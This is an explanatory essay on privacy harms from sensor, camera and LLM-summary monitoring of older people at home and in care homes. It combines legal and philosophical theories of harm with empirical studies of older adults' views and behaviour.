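# Harms from passive observation and memory by AI assistants in eldercare

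## What eldercare assistants observe, remember and report

Eldercare monitoring systems use sensors and software to track an older person's daily life and report on it to someone else, such as a daughter, a care worker or a local official. Families put them in private homes, care homes put them in bedrooms and bathrooms, and some city governments now install hundreds or thousands of them. The usual aim is to notice a fall, a fire or a slow decline. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which around 90 per cent of older adults say they strongly prefer to stay in their own homes. The relatives who worry about them often live elsewhere. China alone had more than 323 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, according to the official count in Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026).

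This kind of monitoring is older than the current wave of AI. AI has mostly added new ways of reporting. Software can now write a paragraph about someone's day or answer a typed question about it, where an earlier product would have shown a step count or sounded an alarm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Tech to Support Older Adults and Caregivers* reviews 50 products and groups them by four purposes: managing a health condition, remote monitoring, help with daily tasks, and emergencies. It also finds that companies' statements about where they use AI are often vague or missing.

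An observing assistant is an AI system that senses, stores, summarises and reports but does not carry out tasks in the home, such as lifting people, fetching things or handing out pills. The ways it could hurt someone are less obvious than those of a robot that helps people out of bed, and they depend a good deal on what the system senses and where the information goes.

### Two meanings of "passive"

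People call these systems passive in two senses. Passive monitoring means collecting data about someone without requiring them to do anything. "Passive" can also mean that the machine takes no physical action.

A device can be passive in the sense that it takes no physical action or in the sense that it needs no action from the user, and some devices are passive in only one of these senses. An emergency pendant takes no physical action, but it works only if the wearer presses it. A gas valve that shuts itself off when it detects a leak acts physically but needs nothing from the resident. *AI robot for seniors can alert family after a call for help* (Knutsson, 2026) describes Tuya Smart's Doova, a home robot that rolls over to a person who calls out in an emergency and opens a live video link to the family. Doova is passive in neither sense when it responds this way. Observing assistants take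 no physical action, and most of them also collect data passively. A smart speaker is a mixed case because its owner has to talk to it but doesn't have to do anything more for it to save what it hears.

Designers want assistants that require nothing of the person, largely because the person may have a cognitive impairment. Dementia is a lasting decline in mental abilities, severe enough to interfere with everyday life, and Alzheimer's disease is its most common cause. Besides memory, dementia affects planning, language, the ability to find one's way, and behaviour, according to *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care*, a review of 48 studies (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2026). Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves everyday independence largely intact. Some people with it develop dementia, while others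 remain stable or improve.

A person with dementia may forget to charge a wristband, or take it off because it itches. So Kadem and colleagues rate wearable devices as better suited to early dementia, and ambient sensors, which are fixed in the room, as better suited to advanced dementia. Ambient sensors need the least cooperation, but people with advanced dementia are also the least likely to understand that the sensors are there.

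### The sensors

The simplest devices each record very little. An infrared motion sensor detects a warm body moving across its field of view, a door contact detects the door opening or closing, and a pressure mat detects weight on a bed. Used together, they can reveal much more. The founder of one American company told KFF Health News' *High-Tech Aging* that its basic package had about a dozen motion sensors, from which adult children might learn that their mother had got up, been to the kitchen, opened the refrigerator and taken her medicine. Engineers at the University of California have built vibration sensors the size of a pill bottle that plug into the wall and map a daily routine from the small vibrations people make when they touch things. Shijia Pan, who developed them, told Badeaux that anything resembling a camera may make people feel intruded upon and behave differently.

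Millimetre-wave radar can detect breathing and heartbeat through clothing. It sends out radio waves between 1 and 10 millimetres long, and their echo changes as the chest moves slightly with each breath and heartbeat. Software then separates the two rhythms. The radar works in the dark and produces no image. Room sensors register everyone in the room, including care workers. Bedroom radar can track a care worker around the room and judge whether he or she has turned the patient, according to *老有所依｜毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026), a report on home monitoring in China.

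Some homes can be monitored without new hardware. In August 2026 the American internet provider Comcast began adding motion sensing to millions of routers already in customers' homes. The router detects disturbances in the Wi-Fi signal between itself and any connected device, and customers have to switch the feature on (Guy, 2026, *Comcast Adds Intrusive Motion Sensing to Wi-Fi Routers*, citing The Verge). Water and electricity meters are less direct and slower, because they register activity only through its effects on water and power use, such as when someone flushes a toilet or boils a kettle. The sociologist 陈昫 (Chen Xu) of Wuhan University told 林 and 乐 that older people find meters the least oppressive form of monitoring, but that help may come late after a heart attack or a stroke.

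Unlike all of these, cameras and microphones capture content. A motion sensor can place a woman in the kitchen at noon, but a camera can show that she was crying and a microphone can pick up what she said on the phone. Makers can limit what is captured or shared. Some systems that Kadem and colleagues reviewed use depth images, which show a body's shape and position but no face, and others analyse the video inside the device and send no footage out of the building.

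Voice assistants also save facts from earlier sessions and use them in later ones (assistant memory). These facts come from what a person chose to say, perhaps months ago and perhaps without thinking of it as data.

### From signal to report

This invented case combines the kinds of product on sale. Ruth is 82 and lives alone. She has motion sensors in her bedroom, hall, bathroom and kitchen, a contact sensor on the front door, and a smart speaker on the kitchen counter. The speaker answers questions and saves facts from what she tells it, such as the name of her pharmacy, her grandson's birthday and her sore hip. Her daughter, who lives two hours away, bought the equipment and receives a written summary of Ruth's week every Sunday evening. Ruth has begun to lose words and miss appointments, and both women have noticed, but she has no diagnosis.

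At ten past two on a Tuesday morning, the sensor in Ruth's bathroom registers only movement. The software combines this with readings from the bedroom and the hall and records an eleven-minute bathroom visit. That record is already an inference, because the readings can't show whether the person was Ruth or a sister staying the night, or whether they went to use the toilet or to look for painkillers.

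Two common ways to interpret the event are to apply a fixed rule and to compare it with a learned routine. The founders of the company in KFF Health News began with a fixed rule: sensors in their own home sent a text message if a relative stayed in the bathroom for more than 30 minutes. To learn a routine, the software collects data for some weeks, works out what is usual for the household, and flags departures from it. Suppose Ruth normally gets up once a night, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 0.7. A night with four visits is (4 − 1) / 0.7, or about 4.3, standard deviations above her average, so a system with its threshold at three would flag it. The night was unusual for Ruth, but nobody can tell from this calculation whether the cause was an infection, a new diuretic or extra tea.

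An assistant can report a flagged event immediately as an alert or later in a summary. Large language models, the text-writing AI behind chatbots, can write these summaries, and Li and colleagues describe one system that does so. Their software turns each reading into a sentence. For example, a record of a Wi-Fi connection becomes a statement that the phone was connected from one time to another. The software puts the sentences in order, and a language model condenses them into an account of each hour. A second set of language-model agents uses the hourly accounts and the underlying data to write one paragraph each on movement, daily activities, cognitive and emotional wellbeing, the weather, and whether the person was using the devices. The system joins these paragraphs into a daily summary. For three months, the researchers sent such summaries, adjusted to the family's wishes, to an older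 woman and her son.

The two underlying systems had scored about 91 and 88 per cent for accuracy in earlier tests, and the team expected roughly the same from the combined system. A more interesting failure came from one kind of summary, which described the woman as having "remained mostly sedentary" and listed her movements around the kitchen. Every sentence matched the data from her watch and the sensors in her home, but she still thought the summary was wrong because it made her sound housebound and included little about walking the dog. The sensors covered her kitchen better than her walks, and the language model summarised the data it had. The study covered only one family, so we can't tell from it how often this happens, but checking each sentence against the data would not have caught the problem.

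By Sunday, Ruth's Tuesday night exists in several forms: the raw readings, the list of events, the model of her routine, and a sentence such as "Ruth's nights were more restless than usual." That sentence is derived data, a term for the transcripts, summaries, scores and alerts produced from a recording. Derived data can last longer than the recording and be stored in a different place. *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a system that recognizes activities on a device inside the home to keep the data secure. This limits how much raw data leaves the house, but a family member who lives elsewhere still has to receive something, usually the conclusion drawn from that data.

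The assistant's reports seldom go only to Ruth's daughter, the obvious recipient. The company that runs the service normally keeps a copy. If an agency or a city pays for the service, its staff see the alerts. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), a study of professional caregivers, points out that designers have mostly pictured the caregiver as an unpaid relative, although paid care workers may come to use these systems too. Comcast reserves the right to disclose information from its motion sensing to third parties for a broad range of reasons, according to the TechCrunch report that Guy quotes.

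### Systems in use

The Chinese schemes are public programmes that use simple sensors. In the Luyang district of Hefei, a government-funded programme that began in 2025 has put door sensors and smoke detectors in the homes of more than 600 people who live alone, most of them 80 or older. If a door has not moved for 24 hours, a community worker receives a phone alert, and a three-tier response brings in family, community workers and officials. Xinhua reports around a dozen alerts a day, or about one per home every seven weeks, which a neighbourhood office can plausibly follow up. The figure includes smoke alarms, and Xinhua does not break it down or give the share of alerts that were real emergencies.

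Guangzhou's civil affairs bureau works with the water company and the power supplier to monitor households through their meters. It builds a separate model for each household from past consumption and raises an alert when use stops for a long time or rises suddenly. In one case reported in 林 and 乐, the system registered two hours of continuous water use at the home of a 76-year-old who lived alone. A worker telephoned and learned that the resident was staying with relatives. The family went to check and found a bathroom tap that was not properly closed. The water was running, as the alert indicated, but the cause had nothing to do with the resident's health. The bureau says that participation is voluntary and that staff send the result of every check back to the utilities to improve the models. The utilities therefore also receive information about why an old person was not at home.

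The bureau describes the Guangzhou work as a pilot in several neighbourhoods and does not say how many homes it covers. Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *上海市民政局关于下达2026年为民办实事项目任务指标的通知* (2026), which assigns the year's targets to the city's districts, calls for smart water meters in the homes of 20,000 older people in special hardship. This is a target from March 2026, not a count of meters installed, but it is more than thirty times the size of the Hefei scheme.

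Care homes can observe more, since they control the building. The director of the Dahua home in Shanghai told 林 and 乐 that radar at the bedside and in the bathrooms tracks whether residents are in bed, monitors vital signs such as breathing and heart rate, and produces regular reports. The home also has a companion robot that talks with residents to keep them company. As they talk, it gathers information about their daily lives, which the home uses to look out for emotional problems. A resident could easily talk with the robot without realising that it was also collecting this information.

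Companies that sell these products to families tend to promise more and disclose less about how many people use them. Hello Ello (2026), a Singapore company, launched a care camera in Singapore and Malaysia in June at 89 Singapore dollars, plus 29.90 a month. The company says the camera learns daily routines, detects falls, fainting, wandering, smoke and distress, and sends a plain-language alert within 60 seconds. Each evening the family gets a short summary. They can also watch live or type a question such as "Where's Dad?" The monthly plan includes 30 days of cloud storage, and families can use a memory card for local storage instead. Hello Ello says only invited family members and caregivers can see the alerts and summaries, and that it does not sell the data or use it to train other AI models. All of this comes from a launch announcement, which gives no test results or user numbers.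 The company describes its core users as adult children in their 40s to 60s, not necessarily the parents in front of the camera.

Other companies use no cameras and advertise this. *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that Michael Nassirian, a former Microsoft executive, built a system of motion sensors after his mother-in-law fell, hurt herself and told no one. The system notifies families when a parent's routine changes, and is similar to Ruth's.

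Audio monitors have a different buyer, the home-care agency. In one product, three small pods plug into wall sockets, including one in the bedroom and one in the bathroom, and software listens around the clock for signs of physical, emotional or cognitive trouble. When it detects a sign, it sends the agency an audio clip, a transcript and a suggested course of action for the family. The seller says that the product captures only events related to care. It also offers agencies insight into how carers and clients get along, so the product listens to carers too. The seller claims to support more than 80 per cent of the largest home-care networks in North America. That figure doesn't show how many homes have pods, because a network counts the same whether it has them in a handful of homes or in all of them.

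### General home assistants

Ordinary household products now do much of the same work for people who never sought out eldercare products. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* lists written descriptions of each recorded event, notifications based on those descriptions, a daily overview called Home Brief, and a search of the video history in everyday language. Google's *Gemini for Home* says that Home Brief condenses hours of footage into an evening summary with clips. Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need* (2025) collected reports of trouble with it from some early users, including ghosts and misidentified animals. Google also sells alerts for familiar faces and 30 days of video history on its Standard plan.

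Subscribers to the company's most expensive plan can ask its home assistant spoken questions about camera footage. In June 2026 the company extended this feature from the United States to all the countries and languages the assistant supports. Droid Life (2026) reproduces one of the company's sample questions, "Did the dog go on the couch today?", which the assistant answers from the indoor camera's history. A son who put a camera in his mother's living room some years ago to guard against burglars may now be able to ask the same sort of question about her.

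Amazon has moved the same way with its voice assistant, Alexa+, which can tell users what their Ring cameras detected on a given day (*Use Camera Event Summaries with Alexa+*). Ring (2026) says that its cameras "learn what's normal for your home", much as the eldercare products learn a person's routine, and that some can recognise familiar faces. According to Amazon, Alexa+ also carries the context of conversations from one device to the next. Amazon says that Bee, another of its assistants, finds trends over weeks in how its user is feeling and shifts in the user's relationships. Bee reports these to the user, but an assistant in Ruth's kitchen could send a similar report to her daughter.

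## Whether watching without acting can cause harm

A robot that lifts Ruth out of bed can drop her. Her motion sensors and smart speaker can't, so a seller or a worried relative might conclude that they are harmless. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. To harm people is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. A system that takes no action changes nothing for the person it observes.
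3. So a system that only observes harms no one.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so anyone who doubts it has to find fault with one of them.

### Worse off than otherwise

In *Privacy Harms*, the American law professors Citron and Solove (2022) understand harm much as the argument does. They draw on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined harm as a setback to someone's interests. His test is whether the interference left the interest in a worse condition than it would otherwise have been.

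The test goes wrong when another cause would have produced the same result. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Batman dies of a heart attack, but a flaming cannonball would have killed him anyway. By the test, the heart attack did him no harm, which is hard to believe. Suppose Ruth's daughter takes away her car keys after reading in a summary that Ruth's front door opened at three in the morning. A neighbour who saw Ruth in the street was about to telephone with the same news. Ruth would have lost the keys either way, so by the test the summary did her no harm, even though it led her daughter to take them.

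The paper's remedy is to use a causal model (a set of equations recording what depends on what) to look for the actual cause of the bad outcome. A defender of the assistant can accept this because the remedy still requires a causal path from the observing to the bad outcome, and the defender claims that a system that takes no action creates no such path.

Inaction can still be harmful when someone has an obligation to act. In a case from *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that would have made him happy. Ordinarily she does him no harm, but if she had an obligation to give him the clubs, he should be compared with how he would have been had she done so, and he is worse off. Suppose Ruth falls and the system registers the fall but sends no alert. She is no worse off than she would be in a house without sensors, but she has lost the help that an alert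 should have brought under the service her daughter pays for. The same difficulty arises if the system sends an alert and nobody answers it.

A simpler objection to the claim that observing changes nothing is that nobody would buy a system that changed nothing. Ruth's daughter pays for the summaries because they may lead her to phone, visit or call a doctor. If the summaries can improve Ruth's life through her daughter's actions, they can also make it worse that way. Anyone defending the claim then has to make a weaker one, that the changes are nearly always good or that other people are responsible for the bad ones. That may be right in many homes, but it needs evidence about those homes.

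### Harm, wrong and risk

Some of the disagreement comes from using "harm" to mean three different things. A harm is a setback to a person's interests, such as health, money, reputation or peace of mind. A wrong is a failure to treat people as they have a right to expect, and it need not leave them worse off. A neighbour who uses Ruth's spare key to sit in her kitchen while she is out, touching nothing, has wronged her even if she never finds out. A person can also be harmed without being wronged, as when a doctor correctly tells Ruth that she should stop driving, which sets back one of her interests. A risk of harm is the chance that a harm will follow, and it can be high even when nothing bad has happened yet.

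### When Ruth knows

Ruth knows that her daughter will read about her nights in Sunday's summary. One night she wants a cup of tea but stays in bed, because she doesn't want her daughter to read that she was restless. Although the sensors do nothing to her, she goes without tea because they are monitoring her.

Citron and Solove call this a chilling effect. Their examples mostly concern civil liberties, but one is closer to Ruth's situation. When news broke that the dating app Grindr had shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, some users told reporters they would stop giving that information to any dating app. How much older people change their behaviour under monitoring is an empirical question.

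The best reply is that the loss comes from Ruth's belief that she is being observed. She would have stayed in bed even if the sensor were a dummy, and she would have got up if it were hidden. She might also welcome the sensors and sleep better for having them. American courts have some sympathy with this reply. In a 1972 case on government surveillance, the Supreme Court refused to treat a "subjective" chill as a substitute for objective harm. But if the harm comes only from what Ruth believes, hiding the sensors from her would remove it, and that would wrong her by deceiving her.

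### When the assistant reports

Sending a report is an act, and the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished it from keeping a report on file in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had sold reports with alerts on people whose names matched entries on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared first and last names but not dates of birth. A car dealership refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing the alert on his report. Of the 8,185 people in the lawsuit, 1,853 had alerts that TransUnion sent to other businesses, and the majority held that they had suffered a concrete harm. The other 6,332 had alerts that stayed in the company's files, which the majority compared to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer, where it harms no one.

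This is about the strongest legal support a defender could want for the argument that "it only watches," although it decides who may sue for damages in federal court and isn't a general theory of harm. It does little to defend Ruth's assistant, which sends out a summary every Sunday.

The summaries are defensible when they are right and the reader means well and responds sensibly. If Ruth really is wandering at night, the wandering is the reason she loses the car keys, and her daughter would be negligent to ignore it. But a summary can mislead even when each sentence in it is accurate. TransUnion argued that its alerts were not literally false, since they mentioned only a "potential match", and the majority answered that a misleading statement was close enough to a false one. The woman in Li and colleagues' study had much the same complaint about the summary that made her sound housebound.

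Software can harm the person it records even if no human hears the recording, when its output feeds a decision about her. In a footnote on defamation, the majority in *TransUnion* wanted evidence that a document had been read and "not merely processed" by machines. That seems right for a program that scans Ruth's kitchen for a cry for help, finds none and discards the sound, because it is hard to see how she is any worse off. But suppose the program detects that she has asked the same question three times and adds a memory score to her file, and the care agency's billing software then moves her to a more expensive plan. She then pays more, although nobody has listened to her or read anything about her.

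### When the record remains

A record also lets other people act later. A log of Ruth's movements could be useful to a burglar, an insurer or a nephew who wants to challenge her will. The defender will say that those people would do the harm, and that until they do there is only a risk. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a driver who is swerving across the road. If she arrives safely, she has no claim for damages.

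Citron and Solove object that with data, the journey rarely has such a clear end. A company may misuse personal data years after receiving it, when the deadline for suing has passed, or it may never misuse it. They also reject the comparison with the desk drawer. In their view, false information in a file is like the mess a guest makes by throwing your clothes on the floor. Your house keeps its value, but you have still lost something. The analogy is weaker for someone like Ruth, who may never learn that the file exists and so never have to live with the mess or clear it up. *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a critique of the ruling, also objects that Congress had expressly given people the right to sue over such violations without proving further injury, and that a jury had found TransUnion at fault.

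Even the majority in *TransUnion* accepted that people facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm may ask a court for an order to prevent it. It left open whether worry about a known risk might itself count as a harm. A family deciding whether to install sensors is more like someone seeking such an order than someone seeking damages, because nothing has happened yet and the family has to weigh the risks.

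Suppose Ruth's speaker starts up by mistake and records ten minutes of a phone call about her will. The company's server erases the recording 30 days later, before anyone has opened it. If no copy survives, Ruth faced a risk for a month but suffered no harm, by the same reasoning as in the case of the swerving driver. The company may still have wronged her, because she had agreed to let the speaker hear her questions but not her phone calls. If she had knowingly agreed to the recording and to its being kept for 30 days, it would be hard to say that the company had wronged her.

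Citron and Solove would also count Ruth's loss of control as a harm, because it injures both peace of mind and the ability to manage risk. Some American courts have found no harm when a cable company illegally kept customers' data, while others accept loss of control as enough. Only the second of Citron and Solove's reasons applies to Ruth. A recording she never knew about can't have disturbed her peace of mind, but it did deprive her of the chance to ask for its deletion.

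### The observer nobody discovers

Suppose an employee of the company that makes the speaker listens to Ruth talking to her sister one evening, tells no one and soon forgets it. Ruth never finds out, so she doesn't change her behaviour. No report has gone out and no recording remains.

One answer is that privacy is itself an interest, so Ruth has suffered a setback without noticing, just as a man is poorer once a thief empties his bank account, even before he checks it. American law gives this view some support, since the U.S. Supreme Court lists "intrusion upon seclusion" as a concrete harm, separate from the disclosure of private information. The defender can reply that the comparison assumes Ruth has lost something, which is the point in dispute. Unlike the man, who will eventually miss his money, she will never miss anything. If any unwanted observation is a harm by definition, calling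 it a harm no longer helps to distinguish trivial cases from serious ones.

The safer claim is that the employee wronged Ruth, which leaves open whether he harmed her. Almost everyone would agree that he had no right to listen, whether or not she lost any dignity. So even if the original argument's claim that "it harms no one" were true, it wouldn't follow that the company may do it.

### Contextual integrity

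The claim that the employee should not have been listening requires an account of who may know what. The most influential account is contextual integrity, the view that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Nissenbaum (2004) developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which older theories did little to explain. Even a critique, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, describes it as a dominant theory, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

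Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information, and transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). Changing any of these five can turn an appropriate flow into a breach. A street camera records only what passers-by could see, but people can't look back at whoever is behind the camera as they can at a passer-by.

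The monitoring company sends Ruth's daughter a weekly summary of Ruth's movements at home, on the understanding that it will help keep Ruth safe. If the daughter forwards it to a brother who wants to sell the house, both the recipient and the purpose change. This can be a breach of privacy even if nobody is worse off. No privacy is lost when everyone involved regards the sharing as proper, however personal the information. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that families must trade privacy for safety whenever information is shared.

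The theory helps less where norms are missing. Families have some idea of what a mother tells a daughter about her health, but few have a settled custom about counting bathroom visits. Nissenbaum points to a deeper difficulty, which is that a raw signal, such as a pulse from a motion detector, has no meaning on its own, so no norm governs it. Software can still infer from it that "Ruth was in the bathroom" and then that "Ruth may be unwell", and a norm that fits the first statement may not fit the second.

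### Privacy from family and from companies

Horizontal privacy is privacy from people one knows, such as Ruth's daughter, neighbours and care workers. Vertical privacy is privacy from companies and governments. The distinction doesn't settle whether a particular flow of information is acceptable, but it shows that protecting one kind of privacy can weaken the other. If Ruth's recordings stay on a memory card in the house, the company sees less, but any relative who picks up the card can see everything on it. If the company keeps the recordings and tells her daughter only that all is well, the daughter learns less but the company holds more. Ruth's daughter knows about one household, while a company may hold small pieces of information about thousands. Citron and Solove point out that losses too small for anyone to sue over can add up to a large one.

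### Seven types of privacy harm

Citron and Solove sort privacy harms into seven types. The examples here apply them to Ruth and are invented.

| Type | What it covers | How it could happen to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Injury or death | An attacker learns from leaked data that she lives alone |
| Economic | Loss of money or value | A fraudster who knows her pharmacy's name poses as the pharmacist |
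| Reputational | Damage to her standing | Relatives call her "confused" after one bad week |
| Psychological | Distress or disturbance | She lies awake wondering what the sensors show |
| Autonomy | Restricted or distorted choices | She goes without her tea |
| Discrimination | Unequal treatment by age, disability or other group | A landlord turns her away because of a memory score |
| Relationship | Lost confidentiality and trust | She stops confiding in her daughter |

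Citron and Solove divide autonomy harms into six subtypes: coercion, manipulation, failure to inform, thwarted expectations, lack of control and chilling effects. They built the list largely to persuade American courts to recognise more harms, so it is deliberately broad. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) finds that people experience privacy harms very differently from how typologies based on American case law describe them. The list is useful for noticing possible harms, but not for determining which matter most to older people.

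### Where the verdicts differ

Suppose Ruth agrees to the Sunday summaries and her daughter uses them kindly, but Ruth still lies awake over them. This flow of information seems to fit the norms of a caring family, so it is probably not a privacy breach on Nissenbaum's theory, but Ruth's distress is a psychological harm on Citron and Solove's list. Their account seems better here, because an appropriate flow of information can still make someone miserable, and Ruth's daughter ought to care about that.

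The verdicts reverse if the company adds a memory score to the summary without telling Ruth. She had agreed to share her movements, but the score is health information, so the flow is probably a breach from the first Sunday. By the simple worse-off test, there is no harm until somebody acts on the score. Citron and Solove could already point to thwarted expectations and a failure to inform. Ruth loses privacy horizontally as well as vertically, because her daughter now receives a judgement about Ruth's mind that Ruth may not have seen.

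Harm is harder to judge when the company keeps years of old motion signals and never analyses them. Contextual integrity offers little guidance, because the signals don't yet mean anything. The majority in *TransUnion* would probably compare them to an unsent letter in a drawer and find no concrete harm. Citron and Solove would see a loss of control. Their view is more useful to Ruth here, because a future program may be able to infer a diagnosis from the signals.

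## What older people object to in being monitored

The example of Ruth's missing cup of tea is invented, but researchers have asked real older people what bothers them about monitoring, and a few have observed how they behave while monitored. The most common complaints are about cameras, monitoring in bathrooms, and having no say over when the monitoring stops. Many people have no complaints, and some like being monitored.

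### Surveillance and attentive care

Surveillance here means continuous watching that records or checks what people do and that they can't easily notice or stop. Attentive care also involves watching, but few mothers would call it surveillance if a visiting daughter noticed a limp and asked about it.

Ruth feels watched by the sensors even though her daughter bought them to help. The watcher's purpose does make some difference, since a landlord might look for grounds to evict. But the sensors also work all night, long after a visit from her daughter would have ended. During a visit Ruth can see her daughter looking at her, but she can't tell which of her trips to the bathroom will end up in the sensors' summary. If her daughter asks how she slept, Ruth can say "fine" and change the subject, but she has no such control over what the sensors report.

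Older people may accept some aspects of monitoring, such as its purpose or visibility, and object to others, such as its continuity or their lack of control over it. A care worker who opens the bedroom door every hour of the night means well and is easy to see, but the resident may be unable to stop the visits and might sleep better with a sensor.

### What 34 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a question. The reviewers searched nine databases for work up to March 2024 and kept 34 studies of older people's views on privacy in passive monitoring. Twenty of the studies took place in North America. Nearly all used interviews (22) or surveys (14), and some used both. Only two were experiments.

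Older people in these studies feared losing autonomy, data breaches, and leaks of confidential information. They were often fairly comfortable with being monitored, except on the toilet or in the shower. Concerns about cameras or visual data came up in fifteen studies, and two found that people accepted activity sensors more readily than cameras. In one study, people preferred monitoring through the home's existing plumbing and wiring because it would focus on the water and electricity rather than on them. This fits the Chinese sociologist 陈昫's view that meters feel the least oppressive.

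One reason people dislike cameras is that a stranger could be watching, according to ARIIA's *Technology privacy and safety* (2023), an Australian evidence summary. People found devices that measure things like heart rate less invasive, even though months of heart readings can reveal more about their health than a picture of someone in an armchair. *I had eyes on me to help me* (2026), an interview study of people with mild cognitive impairment, helps explain this by distinguishing physical privacy, which concerns who can see a person's body or home, from informational privacy, which concerns who can obtain and share facts about the person. Cameras clearly intrude on physical privacy, while a heart monitor mostly threatens informational privacy, a threat that is harder to picture.

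The review can't show how common these objections are. Its search terms required the word "privacy", so studies in which nobody raised the subject were less likely to be included. Only ten of the 34 studies defined privacy, and just three used standardised questionnaires, so "concern" may mean different things in different studies. Most studies focused on privacy from relatives and carers and covered companies only a little. Twenty-four did not report where in the home the devices were, although whether a device was in a hallway or a bathroom was one of the things people cared about most.

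A more serious gap is that 20 studies did not report evaluating their participants' cognition, and most of the others only noted diagnoses or disabilities. Companies sell many of these systems for people with failing memories. When a participant in such a study raises no objection, a reader can't tell whether that person understood what the device did.

### Objections that depend on knowledge

In two of the reviewed studies, participants were less worried because they wrongly believed that their activity trackers collected information only about their movements. In another, participants became more concerned about monitoring as the study went on.

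In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) studied five older people who were learning to use voice assistants. At first the participants expressed little worry. They raised more specific concerns when the researchers interviewed them using cards that described flows of information in terms of contextual integrity, tailored to each person's earlier interviews and device usage logs. The participants had trouble telling the assistant's own functions from other companies' apps, and they did not know who could access their data. By default, for instance, Alexa saves requests to an Amazon account, including background noise and anything it records after activating by accident, so a grandchild who set up the speaker and still has the password can listen to all of it.

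The cards may have prompted some of the new concerns, since almost anyone who goes through the possible recipients of their data will find one they dislike. But that doesn't explain why the participants couldn't answer the factual question of who had access. Five people are too few to show how widespread such gaps are, but the study gives a good reason to distrust surveys that only ask "Are you concerned about privacy?"

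### How people behave under monitoring

Caine, Šabanović and Carter, in *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*, tested whether older people would hide from a monitor. The 18 participants, aged 69 to 88, came from one retirement community. Each named someone who might one day be their caregiver and then, in a house at Indiana University, prepared a pretend surprise birthday party for that person. They had to phone a guest, hang a banner and ice a cupcake while imagining that the caregiver was monitoring them. Six had a camera on the wall, six had a stationary robot with a camera on top, and six had a similar robot that followed them around. No group prepared the party unmonitored, although the scoping review describes such a group. The only comparison with an unmonitored home came from a questionnaire.

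Four of the six people with the wall camera tried to hide what they were doing, compared with two of the twelve with a robot. People covered the camera, held flowers behind their backs, moved the party to another room or spoke vaguely on the phone. One stood with their back to the camera while dialling so the caregiver couldn't see the number.

The researchers had expected people to hide more from the robots, but the camera group hid more. They call the difference significant, but their p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the type of device made no difference) is 0.057, slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05. It also counts only gaps in which the camera group hides more. Since they had predicted the opposite, it makes more sense to count gaps in both directions, which raises the p-value to about 0.11. So the experiment doesn't establish that people hide more from cameras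 than from robots, though it does show that some older people will work around a monitor when researchers give them something to hide.

The questionnaire asked how comfortable people would be doing various things at home, first in general and then with the device present. Comfort fell most for sex with a partner, by 3.4 points on average, followed by other physical contact with a partner (1.9) and taking a shower (1.3). It rose a little for six activities, including arguing, exercising and dancing around the house. Caine and colleagues suggest that people felt safer doing risky things if someone could see them fall. That could explain the increase for dancing, but comfort also rose for expressing political views and watching films. The increases were small compared with how much people's answers varied. The largest, for arguing, averaged 0.72 points with a standard deviation of 2.2, which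 could easily be chance in a group of 18.

People's reactions to an hour or so in a university's house are weak evidence of how they would respond to years of monitoring in their own homes. *Breathing Room in Monitored Space* (Berridge, 2016) uses 49 interviews with residents, relatives and staff to study six apartment buildings for older people on low incomes. For six years, the buildings had offered residents a sensor system designed to need nothing from its users. Some residents took up the system, while others refused it or gave it up. Berridge's *Active subjects of passive monitoring* also reports "creative 'misuse'".

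When the system raised an alert, staff followed it up but chose not to tell the resident why. They worried that residents would find the monitoring intrusive and become dissatisfied with the technology. They also knew that many residents did not realise how much it could detect and would be alarmed to find out. Some residents may therefore have seemed content partly because staff kept this from them. Residents who don't know how much the system detects can't adjust their behaviour to it or decide that they no longer want it.

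The closest real case to Ruth's tea comes from a client of Meals on Wheels, which delivers food to older people. The client, quoted in a talk by Berridge (2021), spoke of being "afraid to do anything" under monitoring. Asked for an example, the client laughed and imagined going to the refrigerator for something off the diet. The client was worried about what might happen and hadn't necessarily gone without anything.

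*Watching over me* (Bradford, Van Kasteren and colleagues, 2018) reports on an Australian pilot in people's own homes. Residents were positive overall, but had a slight tendency to behave differently because they felt watched. In *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes*, one care worker knew of someone who had hung a cap over the camera. These studies make it plausible that monitoring changes what some people do, but they don't measure how much of their ordinary lives people give up over months or years.

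### Feeling watched and feeling in charge

A monitored person may feel less in charge of her life even if she changes nothing about how she lives. Huang (2026) tested this in *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults' Autonomy in Community Smart Care*. Interviews with 15 older people helped shape the questions. An experiment then compared how 233 participants reacted to written descriptions of care in which automated systems were more or less involved. Finally, 298 people answered a survey about smart care in their communities.

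Huang uses "algorithmic care intensity" to mean how much a person feels that automated systems assess them, step in without being asked and arrange what happens next, not how many sensors there are. "Perceived surveillance" is the feeling that a system is continuously observing and recording one's behaviour, body and routines. "Decisional substitution" is the feeling that the system is making one's decisions, and autonomy is the feeling that one still directs one's own daily life and care.

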